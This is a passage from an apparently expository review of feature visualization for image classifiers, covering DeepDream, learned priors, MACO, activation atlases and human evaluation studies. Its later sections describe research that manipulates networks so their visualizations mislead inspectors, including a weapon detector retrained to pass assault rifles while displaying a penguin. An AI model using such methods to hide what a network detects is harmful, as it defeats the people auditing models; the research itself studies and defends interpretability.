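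The images from the middle layers agree with what the researchers saw on the webcam display. Besides the face and text channels, layers 4 and 5 had channels for flowers, fruit and shoulders. The synthesized images for one channel in layer 5 showed fur and pointed ears, and the nine photographs that activated it most were all of cats. Yosinski and colleagues had expected such information to be spread over many channels. Some other channels matched no natural part of an object, and the researchers suggest that the network may divide up the world differently from people.

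### DeepDream and the change of objective

DeepDream began as a private experiment by Alexander Mordvintsev, a Google engineer in Zurich whose job was to keep spam and pornography out of search results. Drawing on an interview with him, Arthur I. Miller writes in *DeepDream* that Mordvintsev woke up just after midnight on May 18, 2015, saw how to write a program he had been thinking about, and sat down to write it.

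Researchers at Oxford had been reconstructing photographs from the activations in a network's middle layers. Mordvintsev instead stopped the forward pass at a middle layer and changed the photograph to strengthen whatever that layer had detected. He started with a picture of a cat, which grew a second pair of eyes on its head, another pair on its haunches and dog-like features all over its body, while spiders appeared in the background. He posted the results on an internal website at about two in the morning, expecting nobody to see them for a while, but it was still the working day at Google's headquarters in California, and the pictures spread through the company.

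Mordvintsev and colleagues described the method publicly on June 18. On July 1 they released the code in *DeepDream - a code example for visualizing Neural Networks* (2015) and invited people to try it on their own pictures.

Until then, researchers had usually chosen one unit or class to maximize. DeepDream maximizes the activity of an entire layer, so the starting picture determines which features grow. The objective is half the sum of the squared activations, over all the layer's channels and positions:

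½ Σ_i a_i²

The slope of this sum with respect to any one activation a_i is a_i, so each unit gets a push in proportion to how active it already is. In Google's notebook, *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*, one line of code does this by copying the activations to the place where backpropagation starts.

Suppose a layer has only two units, a dog detector with an activation of 3 and a bird detector with an activation of 1, and raising a certain pixel by 1 raises the dog unit by 1 and lowers the bird unit by 1. If the objective were the plain sum of the activations, the two effects would cancel and the pixel would not change. With squares, the units' pushes are 3 and 1, so the net push on the pixel is 3 − 1 = 2. The table shows how the two units change with a step size of 0.1.

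| Step | Dog unit | Bird unit | Net push on the pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 3.20 | 0.80 | 2.40 |
| 2 | 3.44 | 0.56 | 2.88 |
| 3 | 3.73 | 0.27 | 3.46 |
| 4 | 4.07 | 0 | 4.07 |

The dog unit's lead grows faster and faster until the rectifier holds the bird unit at zero, where it gets no push. If the bird unit had started ahead, the picture would have turned into a bird. The Google researchers summed up the instruction as "Whatever you see there, I want more of it!" In a real layer, this happens to many units at different positions at once, so dogs can fill one corner of the sky while birds fill another.

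The notebook applies the method to the fifth module of InceptionV1. It shifts the image by up to 32 pixels before each step and rescales the gradient so that every step changes the pixels by the same average amount. It runs ten steps at each of four image sizes, each 1.4 times as large as the one before. A unit's receptive field is a fixed number of pixels wide, so it covers a large part of the scene in the smallest version. The program therefore draws big shapes first, then enlarges them and adds smaller ones, so a dog's ear can end up containing more dogs.

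For the animations, the program enlarges each finished picture by about 5% and feeds it back in, repeating this for 100 frames. Enlarging pushes the edges out of view and stretches the remaining shapes, which gives the network new material to elaborate. The last frame covers a region only about 6 pixels wide in the original 1,024-pixel-wide picture, so the starting picture no longer matters and random noise would work just as well. Some patterns keep recurring in these sequences, and the notebook compares them to basins of attraction, because many different starting images lead to the same result.

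### Bananas, dumbbells and animals in the clouds

Mordvintsev and colleagues were surprised that a network trained only to tell images apart held much of the information needed to generate them. They started from noise and obtained recognizable bananas, using only the prior that neighboring pixels should be correlated as in natural images. This prior would be the same for any class, so the shape of the banana must have come from the network's weights. Yosinski and colleagues similarly concluded that classifiers learn more about an object than they need to identify it. Many people had assumed that a classifier would learn a jaguar's spots and ignore its four legs. Yosinski and colleagues argue that earlier images had looked so poor partly because their priors were too weak.

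This is consistent with the fooling images. A classifier's weights can encode a lot about what a banana looks like and still give high scores to images that look nothing like one. The prior restricts the search to images that show what the weights encode about a banana's appearance.

The same procedure produced the dumbbells with arms. The program drew arms only where they raised the score for "dumbbell", so the images show that the network was using arms as evidence, while photographs alone could have shown only that arms and dumbbells tend to appear together. The idea that the training photographs caused this remained a guess, because the post reports neither a search through them nor a test of how the network classified a dumbbell lying on the floor. Even so, the images revealed a likely fault that an accuracy score could hide, since test photographs from the same source would show arms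 too.

When DeepDream started from a picture of clouds, animals appeared in it. Mordvintsev and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which they describe as mostly images of animals. ImageNet's many dog breeds would also explain why dog features covered the cat. When they ran the method on a second network with the InceptionV1 design but trained on photographs of places, the pictures it generated from noise were full of buildings, which supports their explanation.

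The starting picture also affected what DeepDream added. Horizons tended to fill with towers and pagodas, rocks and trees turned into buildings, and birds and insects appeared among leaves. The layer determined how complex the additions were, and early layers produced only strokes and simple ornaments. DeepDream therefore gives a quick impression of the kinds of features a layer contains. It is less useful for studying a particular unit, because the picture mixes the effects of all the units in the layer.

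### What can excite a unit and what usually does

Synthesizing an image for a single unit shows directly that a certain pattern can excite it, since anyone can run the image through the network and measure the activation. But that pattern may not be what usually excites the unit. Suppose a unit's activation is 2s + 10c, where s is the amount of dog snout in an image and c is the amount of fine checkerboard, and that in photographs s goes up to 5 while c never exceeds 0.05. Snouts then contribute at most 10 to the activation and checkerboards at most 0.5, so in practice the unit is a snout detector. But if a program searches for the image with the highest activation subject to s² + c² = 25, it produces one that is nearly all checkerboard, with s ≈ 1, c ≈ 4.9 and an activation of about 51.

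A prior against fine patterns would make the snout reappear, because the researcher has decided in advance to exclude checkerboards. Excluding them is reasonable if they never occur in photographs. If c stood for something real but uncommon, such as wire netting, the same prior would hide part of what the unit detects.

Real photographs show what excites a unit in practice, at every level of activation, whereas synthesis normally produces only images that excite the unit strongly. But a photograph contains many things at once, and it may not be clear which of them the unit responds to. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert think the main advantage of synthesis is that it separates what causes an activation from what merely tends to accompany the cause.

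## Sharper images, neurons with several meanings and maps of whole layers

The hand-made priors of 2015 suppressed noise, but the images still had unnatural colors and repeated fragments, such as several ostrich heads without bodies. To study single units closely, researchers needed coherent images, and more than one image for a unit that responds to more than one kind of thing.

### A generator network as the prior

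In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) replaced the hand-made priors with a generator, a second neural network that turns a list of numbers, called a code, into an image. The generator had learned to reconstruct ImageNet photographs from their activations in the sixth layer of CaffeNet, a close copy of AlexNet. Its training favored images that resembled the original and that another network could not distinguish from real photographs.

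To visualize a unit h, the program leaves both networks unchanged and adjusts only the code y:

ŷ = argmax_y [a_h(G(y)) − λ‖y‖]

G(y) is the image that the generator produces from the code, and a_h is the unit's activation for that image. The penalty, with λ = 0.005, keeps the numbers in the code small. The program also limits each number to a range typical of real photographs, because the generator produces worse images from unusual codes. The search can reach only images that the generator can produce, which keeps it away from noise.

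The images had realistic colors and often showed whole objects, though faces of people and animals came out badly. Quality was lower for classifiers that differed in design from CaffeNet, such as InceptionV1, and lower still for a 50-layer network called ResNet.

With such a strong prior, it is hard to know whether a feature of the image comes from the unit or the generator. The image for "lawn mower" contained grass, and Nguyen and colleagues took this as a sign that the unit had learned to use grass as evidence. But the generator had also learned from ImageNet, where mowers presumably often stand on grass, so the grass could have come from the generator.

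To test the prior's influence, they trained three networks, each on 1,000 ordinary classes and 1,000 classes of altered photographs. They cut the altered photographs into quarters and rejoined them in random order for the first network, swapped the color channels for the second, and blurred the photographs for the third. The same generator produced normal-looking images for the ordinary classes and cut-up, miscolored or blurry ones for the altered classes. The generator therefore doesn't impose a natural layout, color or sharpness on a unit that has learned something else. The test is less informative about small details, such as the grass under a mower.

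Some images showed no whole object. Dogs, for example, often appeared as patches of fur. Nguyen and colleagues traced this to the training photographs. When the photographs of a class vary widely, a single image summarizes its unit poorly. Only 2% of the school bus photographs showed the bus in a standard view, compared with 49% for the brambling, a small bird. For five classes with few standard views, the researchers moved those views into new classes and retrained the network. The units for the new classes then produced entire buses and standing terriers.

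### Separate images for separate facets

A few months earlier, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, had found a way to show this variety. CaffeNet's "grocery store" unit has to fire for rows of produce and also for a storefront. If synthesis starts from noise, one part of the image may turn into fruit while another turns into a facade. Their program therefore sorts the photographs first:

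1. It runs the roughly 1,300 training photographs of a class through the network and records 4,096 activations from the seventh layer for each.
2. It reduces each list to 50 numbers and then, with a method called t-SNE, to a point on a flat map, where photographs with similar activations lie close together.
3. It divides the points into ten clusters.
4. It averages the 15 photographs nearest the center of each cluster and starts activation maximization from this blurry average.

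For "grocery store", the program generated rows of produce in different colors, a scene with a cashier and a storefront seen from the parking lot. For "bow tie", it generated ties on people and on cats. Units like these are called multifaceted because they respond to several different kinds of images of the same thing. CaffeNet classified some of the produce images as "custard apple" or "fig" first and "grocery store" second, much as a person might.

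Each search starts from real photographs, but in some cases the program clearly did more than sharpen them. Starting from stuffed peppers, it drew whole peppers, and for one hidden unit, starting images of a photocopier and a truck each became a yellow dog. The researchers set the number of facets to ten in advance, so that number is not a finding.

The facets of a class unit follow from its label, so those of hidden units are more revealing. For each hidden unit, the program clustered the 1,000 validation photographs that activated it most. Units in the first two layers had no noticeable facets, and variety increased from the third layer on. One unit in the sixth layer gave an image that blended a turtle with a scuba diver, and its top photographs also included whales and sharks. The unit may detect "something underwater", or the clusters may have mixed several separate responses. Deconvnet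 projections didn't settle which. Researchers later used a related technique, faceted visualization, on CLIP.

### Waves, random shifts and a diversity term

*Feature Visualization* obtained clear images of InceptionV1's channels without a generator or photographs to start from. Its method looks for

z* = argmax_z E_τ[a(τ(x))], where x = F⁻¹(w · z)

The program treats the image x as a sum of waves, ranging from broad shading to fine ripples. The numbers in z set the waves' strengths, and F⁻¹, the inverse Fourier transform, adds the waves together to produce the pixels. The weights w make coarse waves stronger than fine ones, as they are in photographs.

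Suppose that strengthening a coarse wave by 1 raises the activation by 1, while strengthening a fine wave by 1 raises it by 2. If the program changed pixels directly, the fine wave would grow twice as fast. Let w be 10 for the coarse wave and 1 for the fine one. Each wave's change is multiplied by w twice, once in the slope and once when the program converts z back into an image, so the coarse wave grows by 100 for every 2 that the fine wave grows. This prevents noise from dominating the image early. Fine detail can still develop if strengthening it keeps raising the activation, whereas blurring would remove it at every step.

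The program handles color similarly. Red, green and blue tend to rise and fall together in photographs, so the program works with combinations of them that vary independently. This discourages unnatural color contrasts.

Here τ is a random transformation, and E_τ is the average over many of them. At each of 2,560 steps, the program jitters the image by up to 16 pixels, enlarges or shrinks it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and jitters it again by up to 8 pixels. Jitter suppresses patterns that work only at one exact position, and the resizing and rotation do the same for size and angle.

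To show several facets, the program makes several images at once and adds a diversity term to the objective:

C = −Σ_a Σ_{b≠a} cos(G_a, G_b)

G_a is a table that records how strongly each pair of channels fires together in image a, summed over all positions. The cosine is 1 when two images have proportional tables and smaller otherwise. Because the table doesn't record position, the program can't raise C just by moving a dog from left to right. It has to change the textures or parts, which prevents all the images from showing the same facet.

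For unit 143 in mixed4a, ordinary synthesis produced two eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. With the diversity term, some images had no eyes and one had upward curves, so the unit seemed to respond mostly to fur. Its dataset examples were broadly consistent with this and included a spoon with a texture and color similar to dog fur. A unit in mixed5a turned out to respond to many kinds of balls.

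The diversity term can add unrelated details, such as eyes, just to make the images differ. It also doesn't separate facets cleanly, so one image may mix soccer balls with golf balls. The method still spread easily because Google released it as a free library, Lucid. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) also announced notebooks that let anyone run it by clicking a button.

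### A neuron for cats and cars

Some neurons respond to several unrelated things. For neuron 55 in mixed4e, usually written 4e:55, the diversity term produced images of cats, foxes and cars. Olah and colleagues later described it as responding to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They call such neurons polysemantic.

Olah and colleagues conclude that unit 4e:55 isn't responding to a subtle feature that cats and cars share. One such feature could be a pair of round shapes, since a cat's face has two eyes side by side and a car has two headlights. Photographs of cats can't easily rule this out, because they usually show whiskers and fur along with the eyes. But if the unit responded only to pairs of round shapes, adding whiskers to a synthesized image wouldn't increase its response. The images synthesized for 4e:55 contain eyes with whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts.

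The eyes alone would be weak evidence, because the diversity term can add irrelevant eyes. The furry legs are stronger evidence because they have no obvious counterpart on a car. One could erase the whiskers or legs from an image and measure the activation again to test the conclusion directly.

Polysemantic neurons make a network's weights hard to interpret. If two connected neurons each have five meanings, the weight between them could stand for any of 25 relationships. Olah and colleagues think polysemantic neurons result from superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons.

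*Feature Visualization* had already suggested that single neurons may be the wrong units to study. Random combinations of neurons often gave meaningful images, though less often than single neurons did. Activating a "black and white" neuron together with a "mosaic" neuron produced a black-and-white mosaic.

### An atlas of a layer

A layer with hundreds of channels has far too many possible combinations to visualize. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, visualized those that actually occur when InceptionV1 processes photographs:

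1. They ran a million random ImageNet training images through the network and recorded the activations of all the layer's channels at one random position in each. For a layer with 512 channels, this gives a list of 512 numbers per image.
2. They used UMAP, a method similar to t-SNE, to place the million lists on a flat map, with similar lists close together.
3. They laid a grid over the map and averaged the lists in each cell.
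4. They synthesized an image for each average.

In the last step, the program looks for an image whose activations h match the average v in their proportions. It maximizes

(h · v)ⁿ⁺¹ / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)ⁿ

This is the product h · v multiplied n times by the cosine of the angle between h and v. Suppose the average is (1, 1), so that two channels fire equally. An image with activations (10, 0) has a product of 10, and one with (4.5, 4.5) has a product of 9. The product alone would favor the first image, which activates only one of the channels. With n = 1, the scores are 7.1 and 9, so the second image scores higher.

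The atlas of mixed4c, a layer in the middle of the network, has animal heads in one corner, followed by fur, legs and feet, bare ground, and then beaches and water. The opposite side has text and people. The cells with people support classes for things that people use or wear, such as "flute" and "bow tie". Sand and water are separate in this layer, but a single cell combines them in the last layer, mixed5b.

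Carter and colleagues also estimated how much each cell raises the score of each class, and compared pairs of similar classes. One cell that raised the score of "great white shark" more than that of "grey whale" looked like the red stitching on a baseball, or like a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. It raised the score of "baseball" most of all. They predicted that adding a baseball would make the network more likely to mistake a whale for a shark, and pasted one onto a photograph of a grey whale. The network's top answer became "great white shark" with a small baseball and "baseball" with a larger one.

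They then tried ten such patches, each on 1,000 training images of the class they wanted to disguise. The patches changed the answer to the intended class in about two-fifths of the images. Choosing the best corner and size for each image raised the rate to about half. They also compared each patch with a patch of random noise, to check that the patches weren't working just by covering part of the object.

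The researchers predicted errors that nobody had seen and then produced them, which is good evidence that people can learn something true about the network from an atlas. But they selected the patches by hand, tested a single network and reported that many comparisons yield no useful patch, so the success rates don't show how often a prediction from an atlas would come true. Patches optimized by a program work much more reliably. Later attacks on CLIP showed that written words can also serve as patches.

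The baseball cell differs from 4e:55 in that its two meanings look alike. Carter and colleagues call this a "multi-use" feature.

An atlas can also mislead. Averaging may hide an important feature if the grid is too coarse, and a combination that is absent from the sampled photographs can't appear. Different UMAP settings can give different maps, and two layers or two networks are hard to compare because similar features land in different places.

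### Fixing the strength of the waves

The 2017 method works poorly on many later networks, including vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate the patches to one another. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, applied the method to all 1,000 class units of a vision transformer and found that the resulting images had far more fine detail than photographs do. The method's weights on coarse waves slow the growth of fine ones, but in such networks the fine waves eventually appear in the images anyway.

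Their method, MACO, prevents this with a fixed limit. Every wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests lie. People recognize objects mainly by phase. MACO sets all the magnitudes r to their averages over ImageNet and changes only the phases φ:

φ* = argmax_φ E_τ[a(τ(F⁻¹(r · e^{iφ})))]

This halves the quantities to optimize, and random cropping and added noise are the only transformations MACO needs.

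Fel and colleagues gave the class images to six other classifiers, which recognized the intended class in 48% to 97% of the MACO images, depending on the networks involved, compared with 20% to 64% of the images made with the 2017 method. In another experiment, 174 people looked at images for a class unit, then saw two copies of a photograph, each with a different part covered, and chose the copy they thought would activate the unit more. MACO images helped them choose correctly, while the older images gave no significant advantage over seeing no images.

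Leaving out the cropping and noise more than doubled the activation but made the images less natural, so a higher activation doesn't mean a better explanation. Fel and colleagues also acknowledge a drawback of keeping magnitudes natural. If a network relies on patterns that natural images lack, an image may need unnatural magnitudes to reveal them.

MACO images can still be repetitive. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) collects real images that activate a unit and makes the new image produce a similar distribution of activations in earlier layers, instead of maximizing the unit's activation. If a channel that responds to eyes fires strongly at only one position in the real images, an image with nine copies of the same eye is a poor match. The method also gives less weight to channels that contribute little to the unit, such as one for grass when the unit detects an animal's ear.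 Otherwise, the new image could include things that merely accompany the feature in photographs.

For transformers, the choice of unit may matter as much as the prior. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, used MACO to visualize the six neurons that contributed most to each prediction. A vision transformer classified the resulting image the same way as the original photograph 11% of the time. The rate rose to 99% when they instead used features from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents a layer's activations as a few active features from a large set. For a 50-layer ResNet, single neurons did better, at 92% compared with 83% for sparse autoencoder features.

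### Learned priors return

Recent proposals return to learned priors, now using diffusion models, which create an image by removing noise in many small steps. *DEXTER* (2025) adjusts a text prompt until the diffusion model Stable Diffusion produces an image that excites the chosen neurons. In *Structured Visual Landscape*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) encode a photograph with CLIP, shift the code toward a region associated with high activation and use a diffusion model to turn the result into an image, without a separate search for each image. They apply this method to regions of the human brain as well as to artificial units. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) instead visualizes features inside a diffusion model, and keeps some hand-made priors.

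Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that looking for the single best image is a mistake, because the most extreme image is seldom typical. They want to draw random samples from

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(β s(x))

Here p(x) is how likely an image is to occur naturally, s(x) is the feature's activation and β sets how strongly the activation counts. Suppose 99% of natural images give an activation of 0 and the other 1% give 5. With β = 1, the images with an activation of 5 make up 60% of the samples. Activation maximization would choose a bizarre pattern with an activation of 20 and a natural probability of one in a trillion, but that pattern would make up only about 0.02% of the samples here. In practice, a diffusion model stands in for p, and the program nudges the image toward a higher activation at each step.

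Zhou and colleagues tested this on 100 random sparse-autoencoder features of DINOv3, a large vision network. Four people rated how clearly each set of images showed a shared concept, on a scale from 1 to 4, without knowing which method had made it. The new method averaged 2.92, compared with 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for a method that uses text prompts. Prompts may do poorly because many features are hard to put into words.

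These ratings measure how clear the images are, but a clear image can still misrepresent the feature. Zhou and colleagues concede that their prior may favor natural-looking explanations and miss unnatural patterns the network uses. Their method is also slower than MACO and needs more memory.

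## Tests of synthetic images on people and on altered networks

Asking people to use synthetic images to predict how a unit will respond to a new image is a stricter test than asking them how clear the synthetic images look. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran such a test on units in the middle of InceptionV1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. They included ordinary photographs only as a baseline, but the photographs helped people more than the synthetic images did.

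### A choice between two photographs

Each trial concerns one channel. Nine reference images that activate the channel very strongly appear on one side of the screen, and nine that activate it least appear on the other. Two new photographs appear in the middle, one from the top of the channel's activation range and one from the bottom, and the participant has to pick the one from the top. This is a forced choice, meaning that "don't know" isn't an option, so guessing gives 50% correct.

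Suppose the channel responds to yellow and black stripes. The nine synthetic images on the right show wavy yellow and black bands, while the nine on the left show smooth blue swirls. The two photographs show a bee on a flower and a sailboat under a clear sky. The participant matches the bands to the bee and clicks a number from 1 to 3 below that photograph, which records both the choice and the participant's confidence in it. The program then shows the correct answer. In the other condition, the reference images are real photographs, perhaps of wasps and warning tape on the right and open water on the left.

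Ten people took part in the first experiment and 23 in the second. The margins in the table are two standard errors.

| Reference images | Participants | Correct with synthetic images | Correct with photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine strongest and nine weakest | 10 | 82 ± 4% | 92 ± 2% |
| Nine strongest and nine weakest | 23 | 72 ± 4% | 91 ± 3% |
| One strongest | 23 | 64 ± 5% | 73 ± 4% |

Without reference images, people were close to chance, so the synthetic images helped. But photographs helped more in every comparison, and when participants answered correctly, they were also more confident and almost four seconds faster with photographs. The score for synthetic images was ten points lower in the second experiment, while the score for photographs hardly changed, so the often quoted 82% for synthetic images may be too high.

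Borowski and colleagues found that people who knew convolutional networks did no better than laypeople, and that channels the researchers picked for their clear images gave only slightly better results than random ones. These findings gave little support to critics' suspicions that published synthetic images work only for experts, or only for carefully chosen units.

The photographs might seem to have an unfair advantage because participants also had to judge photographs, but Borowski and colleagues reply that an explanation is meant to show how a network handles natural images. A more serious limitation is that people can choose correctly without knowing which part of the image matters. If a channel detects grass and its top photographs all show dogs on lawns, someone who looks for a dog will usually be right. Synthetic images are supposed to prevent this confusion, but the task can't show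 whether they do.

### Covering part of a photograph

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) addressed this problem in a second experiment, described in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activates a channel of InceptionV1 and made two copies, each partly covered by a square of 90 by 90 pixels. In one copy they placed the square where it lowered the activation most, and in the other where it left the activation highest. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the channel more. In the example of the bee, one square might cover the bee and the other the flower, and a person who thought the channel detected flowers would choose wrongly.

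The study drew on 323 people recruited online and two of the researchers. For the main comparison, five groups of 50 people each saw a different kind of reference image:

| Reference images | Correct |
|---|---|
| Nine synthetic images | 67 ± 4% |
| Nine photographs, or nine photographs blurred except for the most important patch, or five photographs and four synthetic images | 66% to 67% |
| None | 60 ± 3% |

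Simple rules did nearly as well. Always choosing the copy that left the main object visible scored 63%, as did always choosing the copy whose covered patch had the least contrast. The two researchers, who designed the task, scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the other participants.

Synthetic images therefore gave no measurable advantage in the task where they should have been most useful. But photographs also improved on people's unaided guesses by only a few points, and the margins were wide enough that the experiment could have missed a modest difference. A square of fixed size also can't isolate a small feature. The poor result may be due more to the 2017 method than to synthesis in general, since MACO images helped people in the similar experiment by Fel and colleagues.

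### More networks and harder choices

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) extended the first task to 767 units in nine networks. The networks ranged in size from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million weights, to one with 89 million, and two were trained on 400 million images. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks.

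With photographs as references, people answered correctly about 80% of the time for every network. None of the newer networks was easier to understand than InceptionV1, and synthetic images again helped less than photographs. The comparison between networks is less fair for synthetic images, because earlier researchers had tuned the method mainly on InceptionV1. Zimmermann and colleagues tried to correct for this by setting the number of steps and the strength of the diversity term separately for each network. They made no synthetic images for vision transformers because they knew of no generally accepted method for doing so.

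The synthetic images from one network, a ResNet-50 trained to resist tiny, deliberately misleading changes to its input, were clearly more helpful than those from the ordinary version. Fewer meaningless patterns excite such a network's units, so a search for images that excite a unit is less likely to end in a meaningless pattern.

Zimmermann and colleagues first tested people on two photographs from the extreme ends of each unit's range. For two of the networks, they then used slightly less extreme photographs, with the stronger one near the 99th percentile. The most worrying result was that accuracy dropped sharply with photographs as references and fell close to chance with synthetic images. Both kinds of reference image come from the very top of a unit's range, and people evidently learn little from them about the rest of the range.

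Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing all of InceptionV1 with human participants, about 7,000 units by their count, would take over 200,000 responses and cost around $25,000. Other researchers have therefore tried to replace the participants with programs. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) used a standard measure of image similarity to make the same choices, and found that it agreed with people well enough for a first approximation. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) introduced scores for how clear a unit's dataset examples are and how many different meanings they contain. In its user studies, the scores were often more reliable than the participants.

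Such programs measure whether a set of images has something in common, but not whether the common element activates the unit. A recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still recommends tests in which people predict a model's behavior on new inputs, with a comparison group that sees no explanation.

### Networks built to deceive

The experiments on people assume that a unit's synthetic image is at least somewhat related to how the unit responds to photographs. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built networks in which the two are unrelated.

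Their first method adds a small "fooling circuit" to InceptionV1. Suppose that unit F responds to feathers and unit D to donuts. The aim is to build a unit A that responds to feathers in photographs but produces a donut when someone visualizes it. The circuit needs a detector, E, which outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image. This is easy to train, because synthesis starts from noise and its images look unnatural at every step. The remaining units combine these signals, with k standing for any large number:

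B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

For a photograph, the large number holds B at zero, and A copies the feather unit. For a synthetic image, it holds C at zero, and A copies the donut unit. The table shows four made-up cases with k = 100.

| Input | E | F | D | B | C | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of feathers | 1 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Photograph of a donut | 1 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
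| Synthetic image with feathers | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Synthetic image with a donut | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

Activation maximization stays in the last two rows throughout, so it can raise A only by producing a donut. Geirhos and colleagues added such a circuit to every unit in the final layer and could make each unit display the image of another. They could also replace D with a filter that contained a picture, which made one unit display the Mona Lisa. The detector was right 99.49% of the time, and the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

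The second method needs no detector. Synthetic images usually activate a unit far more strongly than any photograph does, so Geirhos and colleagues added filters that output zero until the activation exceeds the highest value reached by a photograph. Above that value, the added filters determine the image. In a ResNet-50, this made the synthetic images for all 512 units in one layer nearly identical, and the network's accuracy did not change.

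Anyone who inspects the wiring could find these added parts. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, avoided them by retraining the existing weights. Let q be the current image and t the picture that the attacker wants to appear. They trained the unit so that, in the region between the starting noise and t, its slope is

γ(t − q)

This slope always points straight at t, and each step of the search covers the same fraction of the remaining distance. If the fraction is 10%, about 0.5% of the starting distance is left after 50 steps. A second part of the training keeps the network's responses to real images close to what they were before.

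To show the danger, Bareeva and colleagues built a weapon detector on top of CLIP and trained it to classify assault rifles as harmless. Visualizing the feature responsible normally produced an image of a rifle, but after the attack it produced a penguin. The detector still classified every assault rifle as harmless and still caught 98% of other weapons. The attack worked less well on an ordinary ResNet-50, where the visualization reproduced only parts of the target image, a Dalmatian with a tennis ball.

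Dataset examples can be manipulated too. In *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023) retrained AlexNet so that photographs of goldfish became the top examples for many channels in its last convolutional layer. Accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. The synthetic images barely changed, and one still suggested that its channel detected cats, although most of that channel's top photographs now showed goldfish. The channel did respond most strongly to goldfish after the attack, but its top photographs were no longer typical of what it otherwise responded to.

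### Different routes through an ordinary network

Most networks contain no such tricks, and Geirhos and colleagues say that such an attack may rarely be plausible. They asked whether an ordinary network also handles synthetic images differently from photographs.

Geirhos and colleagues used units in InceptionV1's final layer, because each is labeled with the class it should detect. If the synthetic image for "cat" shows what the network uses to recognize cats, it should activate roughly the same units in earlier layers, such as units for paws or fur, as photographs of cats do. For each layer, they ranked the activations from strongest to weakest and calculated how well the rankings for two images agreed. They scaled the results so that 1 is the average agreement between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the average for two photographs of different classes. The test covered ten random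 classes, with ten synthetic images for each.

The synthetic images scored around 0 through the first two-thirds of the network, where a synthetic cat was no more similar to a photograph of a cat than a photograph of a pizza would be. The similarity rose only in the last third.

A reviewer suggested that any unfamiliar kind of image might fail in this way, so Geirhos and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other collections of photographs, one of which contains only objects outside ImageNet's classes. Two photographs of the same unfamiliar object still produced much more similar activations than a synthetic image and a photograph of its class did, except in the last few layers. Unfamiliar content alone therefore doesn't explain the result.

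The test shows that the network processes synthetic images differently from photographs, but it is less clear that the images misrepresent the units. An image that isolates the cause of an activation leaves out the background that photographs of a class often share, which should lower its score. The rankings also include every position in a layer, so an image with many small cat faces could score badly even if it activated the right channels. And the test covers only class units in one network, whereas most of the unexpected features are channels in the middle layers, which have fewer layers between them and the pixels. Still, a score of 0 in layers that are supposed to detect parts of objects is much lower than I would expect from these effects alone.

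### What a maximum can guarantee

Geirhos and colleagues proved that no improvement can make feature visualization reliable for every network, although better synthesis might produce images that pass this test. They assumed a perfect visualization, which gives the images with the highest and lowest possible activations, along with those activations, f_max and f_min. They then asked whether a person could use this information to predict the activation for a new image.

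Someone who knows only a unit's maximum and minimum activations can guess the midpoint, (f_max + f_min)/2, for any new input and never be wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues proved that for neural networks in general, no way of interpreting the visualization can guarantee a smaller error, or even guarantee a correct judgment of whether the new activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

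Very different functions can have their minimum and maximum at the same inputs. For example, two units' activations might depend only on an image's brightness, both rising from 0 for black to 1 for white. At medium gray, the first unit's activation is 0.02 and the second's is 0.98. Both units produce the same visualizations, black for the minimum and white for the maximum, so the visualizations don't show how differently the units respond to gray.

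A guarantee requires knowing something else about the unit, for example that its activation changes very slowly as the image changes. By the same argument, a handful of top photographs don't determine the rest of a unit's behavior.

The proof concerns the worst case and doesn't establish how often training produces units that would mislead someone, a question Geirhos and colleagues leave open. It is therefore compatible with the experiments in which people did better than chance. Geirhos and colleagues also used the human scores for 84 units of InceptionV1 to look for a sign of which units are safer to interpret. People understood a unit somewhat better if the first steps of the search ran in a nearly straight line (a rank correlation of −0.36 between the size of the turns and the score). This is only a hint, because a second measure of straightness showed no such relationship.

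### Reading both kinds of image together

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, who developed the method, recommended looking at dataset examples as well as synthetic images, because synthesis isolates what causes a unit to respond but doesn't show what usually excites it. They wrote in 2017 that "by itself, feature visualization will never give a completely satisfactory understanding", a sentence that Geirhos and colleagues quote. Zhu and Cangelosi repeated in 2025 the claim that synthesis isolates causes.

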